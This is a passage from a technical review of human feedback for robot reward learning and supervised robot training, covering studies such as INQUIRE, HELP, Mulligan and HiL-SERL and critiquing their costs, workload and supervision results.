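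Theory gives a more general ranking, under idealised conditions. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, consider a supervisor who never makes mistakes and can give unlimited feedback of one kind. As with the pushes described earlier, the reward of a path is θ · Φ, a weighted sum of its features. Each piece of feedback rules out the weights that violate

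θ · (Φ(preferred path) − Φ(rejected path)) ≥ 0

The forms of feedback differ in which pairs of paths they can compare. A demonstration ranks the best path above every alternative from the same starting state. A correction ranks a better path above the robot's own from the same start. A stop ranks halting above continuing along the same path. A comparison can involve any two paths, so an unlimited number of comparisons would cover every pair the other forms could supply.

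It follows that the weights consistent with all possible comparisons are a subset of those consistent with all possible demonstrations, corrections or stops. Larian and colleagues prove that the subset is strictly smaller if at least one comparison adds something the other form doesn't imply. For example, perfect demonstrations of inserting a peg may not reveal whether scraping the rim is better or worse than snapping the peg, because the demonstrator does neither. A comparison of two bad runs can show which is worse, so comparisons are a natural way to convey severity.

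These results do not mean that comparisons take less human effort. The proofs allow any number of answers and ignore the time each one takes. If a robot arm has 100 possible paths from one starting position, and their scores are unrelated, one perfect demonstration identifies the best path. Finding it through pairwise comparisons takes 99 answers. Features that many paths share would reduce this number, but people's mistakes would increase it.

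The ranking reversed when the researchers tested limited feedback. In a small grid world with two features, demonstrations left the fewest reward functions still possible at every budget from 1 to 20 queries. Comparisons came close only at around 15 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off much earlier, because repeated answers ruled out many of the same reward weights. Even this test counted a whole demonstration and a single stop as one query each.

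In one setting that matters for safety, a grid world with lava, an algorithm that chose its queries at random learned more from stops than from comparisons. This was because the stops clustered just before the agent entered the lava, while random pairs of paths seldom differed in whether they touched it. A comparison can convey more in principle, but only if someone finds a pair that involves the danger.

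Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward uncertain in another. If an arm never works near anything fragile, no amount of feedback of any kind will show how much speed it should give up to protect a fragile object. Their algorithm therefore chooses the environments first and then the queries. In the lava world, it needed an average of 5.5 environments when the feedback was demonstrations and 12.0 when it was stops.

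### Lower physical effort, uncertain mental savings

In the comparison from *Asking Smarter Questions* described earlier, answering preference questions was far less physically demanding than demonstrating corrections by hand (3.8 against 31.7). Overall workload was 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for the demonstrations. Excluding physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7, so there is no evidence that the remaining, largely mental, load differed.

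The ratings came from separate groups of 12 people, so differences between the groups could have affected them, and the groups were too small to show that the mental load is equal. The published test statistics imply a 95% interval for the difference from about 15 points in favour of the questions to about 9 points in favour of the demonstrations.

The main contribution of *Asking Smarter Questions* is a way to use questions after demonstrations. A person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. Given a diagnosis of which features the demonstrations taught well, the method keeps what the robot learned about those features and discards the rest. The robot then asks about pairs of paths that differ in the neglected features. In simulation, after five questions, this gave a 13.0% higher reward than starting from everything the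 demonstrations seemed to show.

In the study with people, targeting the questions and telling participants which feature to look at each improved learning, and telling them the feature also reduced their workload. But if the robot wrongly decides that a demonstration neglected a feature, it throws away good information and has to ask for it again.

The participants judged simulated movements because a real arm that follows arbitrary paths is unsafe. A safety filter would have allowed a real arm to show its options, but people would then have seen only acceptable behaviour. A reward model trained only on such behaviour tends to overrate behaviour that people would reject. Asking people about dangerous behaviour may therefore require simulated or recorded examples.

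### Choosing the next question

Instead of fixing the order in advance, a robot can decide which form to request each time. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, introduced an algorithm that chooses between demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and thumbs ratings. It keeps many guesses at the reward weights and works as follows:

1. For each form, find the query with the highest expected information gain across these guesses.
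2. Divide that gain by the logarithm of the form's cost.
3. Make the query with the highest score.
4. Adjust all the guesses to fit the answer and everything the person has said before.

Fitzgerald and colleagues set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a rating. The next table combines these costs with invented information gains for a peg task. The score is the gain divided by the natural logarithm of the cost. In the later case, the arm has already seen a demonstration from its starting position, so another would mostly repeat the first.

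| Query | Cost | Early gain (bits) | Early score | Later gain (bits) | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Correction | 15 | 1.3 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Comparison | 10 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Thumbs rating | 5 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.6 | 0.37 |

The robot first requests a demonstration and later a thumbs rating. If it ignored cost, it would choose a comparison in the later case.

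The logarithm understates the relative cost of high-cost queries. A demonstration has four times the cost of a rating, but the algorithm divides its gain by a number only 1.9 times as large. Dividing by the cost itself, as in a rate of bits per second, would favour the rating even in the early case. The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of cost. If the costs were 200, 150, 100 and 50, their ratios would be the same, but the later choice would switch from the rating to the comparison. A designer who has measured times in seconds should therefore divide by the time itself.

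Fitzgerald and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated problems. When every form was assumed to take the same effort, it usually requested one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. In a problem without demonstrations, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries before switching. When the forms took unequal effort, it used more thumbs ratings, at the start in one problem, in the middle in another and throughout in a third.

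On average, the algorithm learned more accurate rewards than agents that used a single form of feedback or that always asked for three demonstrations followed by comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when all 20 queries had to start from the same state. It also achieved the best average accuracy for the human effort required.

The simulated teacher always gave the best available answer, and the costs were examples rather than measurements. When real people make mistakes, a clumsy demonstration may still show roughly what to do, but a mistaken thumbs-up or thumbs-down conveys the opposite of what the person meant. INQUIRE assumes that every form is equally reliable, so it would probably overvalue ratings from a distracted supervisor. Its cost for each answer also omits the time someone spends watching a robot in case it fails, and its gain omits the harm an answer could prevent.

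### Dividing the work between two people

A takeover combines several jobs: watching, deciding when to intervene, steering, and often resetting the scene. In *HELP* (2026), Zhai, Zhang and colleagues divide these jobs between two people who supervise twelve robots:

- The floor operator walks among the robots, presses a key on a portable keyboard when one needs help, and resets the scenes.
- The teleoperator stays at a virtual-reality station and steers whichever robot needs a takeover.

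The key press works much like a stop signal, making the robot discard its planned actions and wait for the teleoperator to connect. Each press is also a training example for a model that predicts when a takeover is necessary. Learning to steer well enough to provide good training data can take weeks or months, so the trained teleoperator does only the steering. The floor operator also learns where the policy tends to fail and sets up those situations more often.

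After the episodes, a model called VLAC-CUT filters the robots' unassisted behaviour, keeping segments in which a robot made progress or recovered from a mistake and removing those in which it was idle or caused a failure. The next version of the policy trains on the kept segments, the takeovers and the original demonstrations in roughly equal parts.

The researchers tested the system on four laboratory tasks, such as putting a beaker in a refrigerator and moving test tubes between racks. Final success rates were 80 to 95%, and the robots completed 1.7 to 4.2 times as many tasks per hour as with the original policy.

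A separate comparison held the number of takeovers constant. Adding the selected segments made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large as with takeovers alone, and the gain in tasks per hour 1.2 to 3.43 times as large. This is evidence that reviewing recordings can improve a policy more for the same number of takeovers. It doesn't measure the benefit of having two specialised operators, since both policies came from the same arrangement.

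The results over successive rounds suggest that the selected recordings helped the robot avoid mistakes, after takeovers had taught it to recover from them. On the refrigerator task, the first round raised output from 10 to 19 successful tasks per hour, but each attempt took longer because the policy had learned to make mistakes and then recover. The second round drew on more successful unassisted runs, and output rose to 42 per hour.

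VLAC-CUT is far from a reliable safety reviewer. When tested on detecting moments when a task moved backwards, it had an average precision of 39%, compared with 22% for the best alternative. It also discards harmful segments instead of teaching the policy to avoid them, because Zhai and colleagues found no reliable enough way to use them as negative examples.

Spreading one person's attention over twelve robots also makes silence less informative. In the earlier example, an attentive supervisor's silence lowers the chance that an action is dangerous from 10% to 1.2%. If the supervisor sees each robot only a twelfth of the time, silence lowers it only to about 9.4%. The floor operator will usually miss a brief scrape, though a jammed arm may still be jammed when they next look at it.

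The teleoperator's time is also limited. If all twelve robots needed a four-second takeover every 30 seconds, the steering alone would take 48 seconds in each 30-second period. The arrangement therefore works only if the policies already succeed most of the time and the robots can wait safely for help.

### Choosing where episodes start

A supervisor learns little by watching a robot repeat what it already does well. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that succeeded 86% of the time, with 95% of its failures coming from a quarter of the possible starting positions. It failed about 53% of the time from those positions and about 1% of the time from the rest. Fifty episodes with random starts would contain about seven failures, while fifty from the difficult quarter would contain about 27. Starting episodes from the difficult positions could therefore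 give the supervisor nearly four times as many useful moments for the same amount of watching.

The difficult positions aren't known in advance, so Mulligan searches for them in rounds:

1. Run the current policy without help from a new set of starting positions.
2. Put the positions where it failed on the list for the next round, usually up to a limit of half the list.
3. Fill the rest with positions as far as possible from any already tried.
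4. Run the policy from every position on the list while a person watches and takes over when necessary.
5. Retrain the policy and repeat.

Sometimes a takeover shows the robot only how to recover from a mistake. If the robot drops a nut on the way to a peg, the takeover shows how to pick it up again but not how to carry it without dropping it. The operator can then put the objects back in their original positions and demonstrate the whole task. This demonstration counts as one of the round's episodes, so it doesn't increase the total number.

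Ankile and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that inserted a marker into a holder, put a nut on a peg and routed a cable through two clips. With the same number of supervised episodes, the final policies succeeded 34, 10 and 16 percentage points more often than policies trained using HG-DAgger with random starts. Better starting positions account for only part of these gains. The researchers also trained a model on all the data, including failures, to choose the best of several actions that the policy proposed.

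Other tests examined the components separately. In simulation, chosen starting points worked better than random ones with the same learning method. On the real marker task, the extra demonstrations raised success after the first round from 14% to 38%, but success was almost equal with and without them after the second. Full demonstrations seem to help most while the policy still lacks the basic behaviour.

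The method doesn't reduce the need for supervision, because it deliberately puts the robot where it is likely to fail and someone has to be ready to intervene. With that help, the robots completed 98% of the 1,009 new collection episodes. The method also requires starting conditions that a person can list and recreate, so it can revisit an awkward peg position but not a hazard that nobody thought to vary.

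### When takeovers come too early

Ankile and colleagues also tried HiL-SERL, a reinforcement learning method in which a person takes over during training, on two versions of a simulated task, fitting a square nut onto a peg. The peg stayed in one place in the easier version, but in the harder one it moved and the nut could start in a wider area. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, except the first, which combines three runs with different patterns of takeover.

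| Task | When takeovers began | Steps at end | Operator hours | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | From the first step | 90,000–130,000 | 12.0 in total | 0% in all three |
| Easier | After 150,000 steps, at 36% success | 300,000 | 3.1 | 94% |
| Easier | Never | 300,000 | 0 | 90% |
| Harder | After 200,000 steps, at 0% success | 500,000 | 7.9 | 2% |

Training with takeovers from the first step failed even on the easier task. None of the 637 training episodes without a takeover succeeded, whereas a run with no operator had reached 26% success by step 130,000. Once the policy could sometimes do the task alone, takeovers appeared to speed up learning. The policy first reached 80% success after 210,000 steps with an operator and 250,000 without one. The difference between the final success rates, 94% and 90%, is too small to mean much.

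A fault in the gripper control affected some of the early takeovers, but one of the three runs used the corrected software throughout and also ended at 0%. With only one run per pattern, the size of the effect is uncertain. The result still fits the advice from the nudge experiments, which is to start with a policy that succeeds at least 10 to 20% of the time.

The failure on the harder task is due to this combination of takeovers and reinforcement learning, since Mulligan's own learning method started with the same 200 demonstrations and reached 86% on that task. Its policy imitated the operator's actions directly.

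The harder task also shows how help can hide a policy's weakness. Late in training, the operator took over in 85 to 96% of episodes, and the success rate rose to 95%. In tests without the operator, the policy succeeded only 2% of the time.
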